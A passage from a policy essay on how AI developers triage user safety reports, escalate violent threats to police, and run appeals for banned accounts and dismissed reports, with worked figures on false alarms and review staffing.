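With about 11 false alarms for every serious report, reviewers may get used to clicking "no action". A manager can check for this by adding known serious cases to the queue. Some reports are also too urgent to wait in that queue, such as one sent on Friday warning that a classmate plans to attack a school on Monday. The form could ask whether anyone might get hurt in the next few days and, if so, send the report to staff who are on duty day and night. Hospitals, schools and crisis lines could have a route that skips the filter, since they are less likely to raise false alarms.

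Fast reporting does not help if nobody knows what to do next. According to slides on the EU site Better Internet for Kids (2026), OpenAI's staff had flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for signs of potential violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the police. Months later, the user allegedly killed eight people and injured 25 in Tumbler Ridge. The decision after the warning mattered, and a better complaint form would not have changed it, because the warning came from inside the company. SB 53's 24-hour rule would probably not cover a threat like this either, because a planned shooting by one person is not a critical safety incident.

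A developer should therefore decide in advance which threats it will report to the police, and who can make that decision at any hour. It shouldn't forward every report the filter flags. In the example, about 92 of every 100 flagged reports are not serious, and an armed police visit to an innocent teenager can itself cause harm. A trained person needs to read the conversation promptly before the developer contacts the police.

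### Appeals

Both the person who files a report and the person it accuses may need the decision reviewed. A filter can dismiss a serious complaint, or someone can lose an account because of a false accusation.

Developers already offer appeals to people who lose their accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received about 52,000 appeals (about 3.6% of bans) and overturned 1,700 bans (about 3.3% of appeals). The low success rate could mean that Anthropic rarely bans anyone by mistake, or that its reviewers rarely change their minds. An outsider could find out which by rechecking a random sample of the rejected appeals.

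Someone whose report is dismissed has a weaker position. OpenAI's general appeals process is for people whose content or activity the company has acted against, although users in the EU can challenge certain other moderation decisions. In the example, 100 people with serious complaints would need a way to ask again. If half of them did so, along with 1% of the people whose reports were not serious, there would be 50 + 9,890 = 9,940 requests. Handling them would take about 14 more people, and only one request in 199 would be serious.

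Few second requests would reveal a mistake by the filter, but reviewing them would still be more efficient than checking a random sample of the reports it had set aside. Staff would have to read about 9,900 randomly chosen reports to find one serious case. A second request would be about 50 times as likely to reveal a mistake, and the developer could use each mistake to improve the filter.
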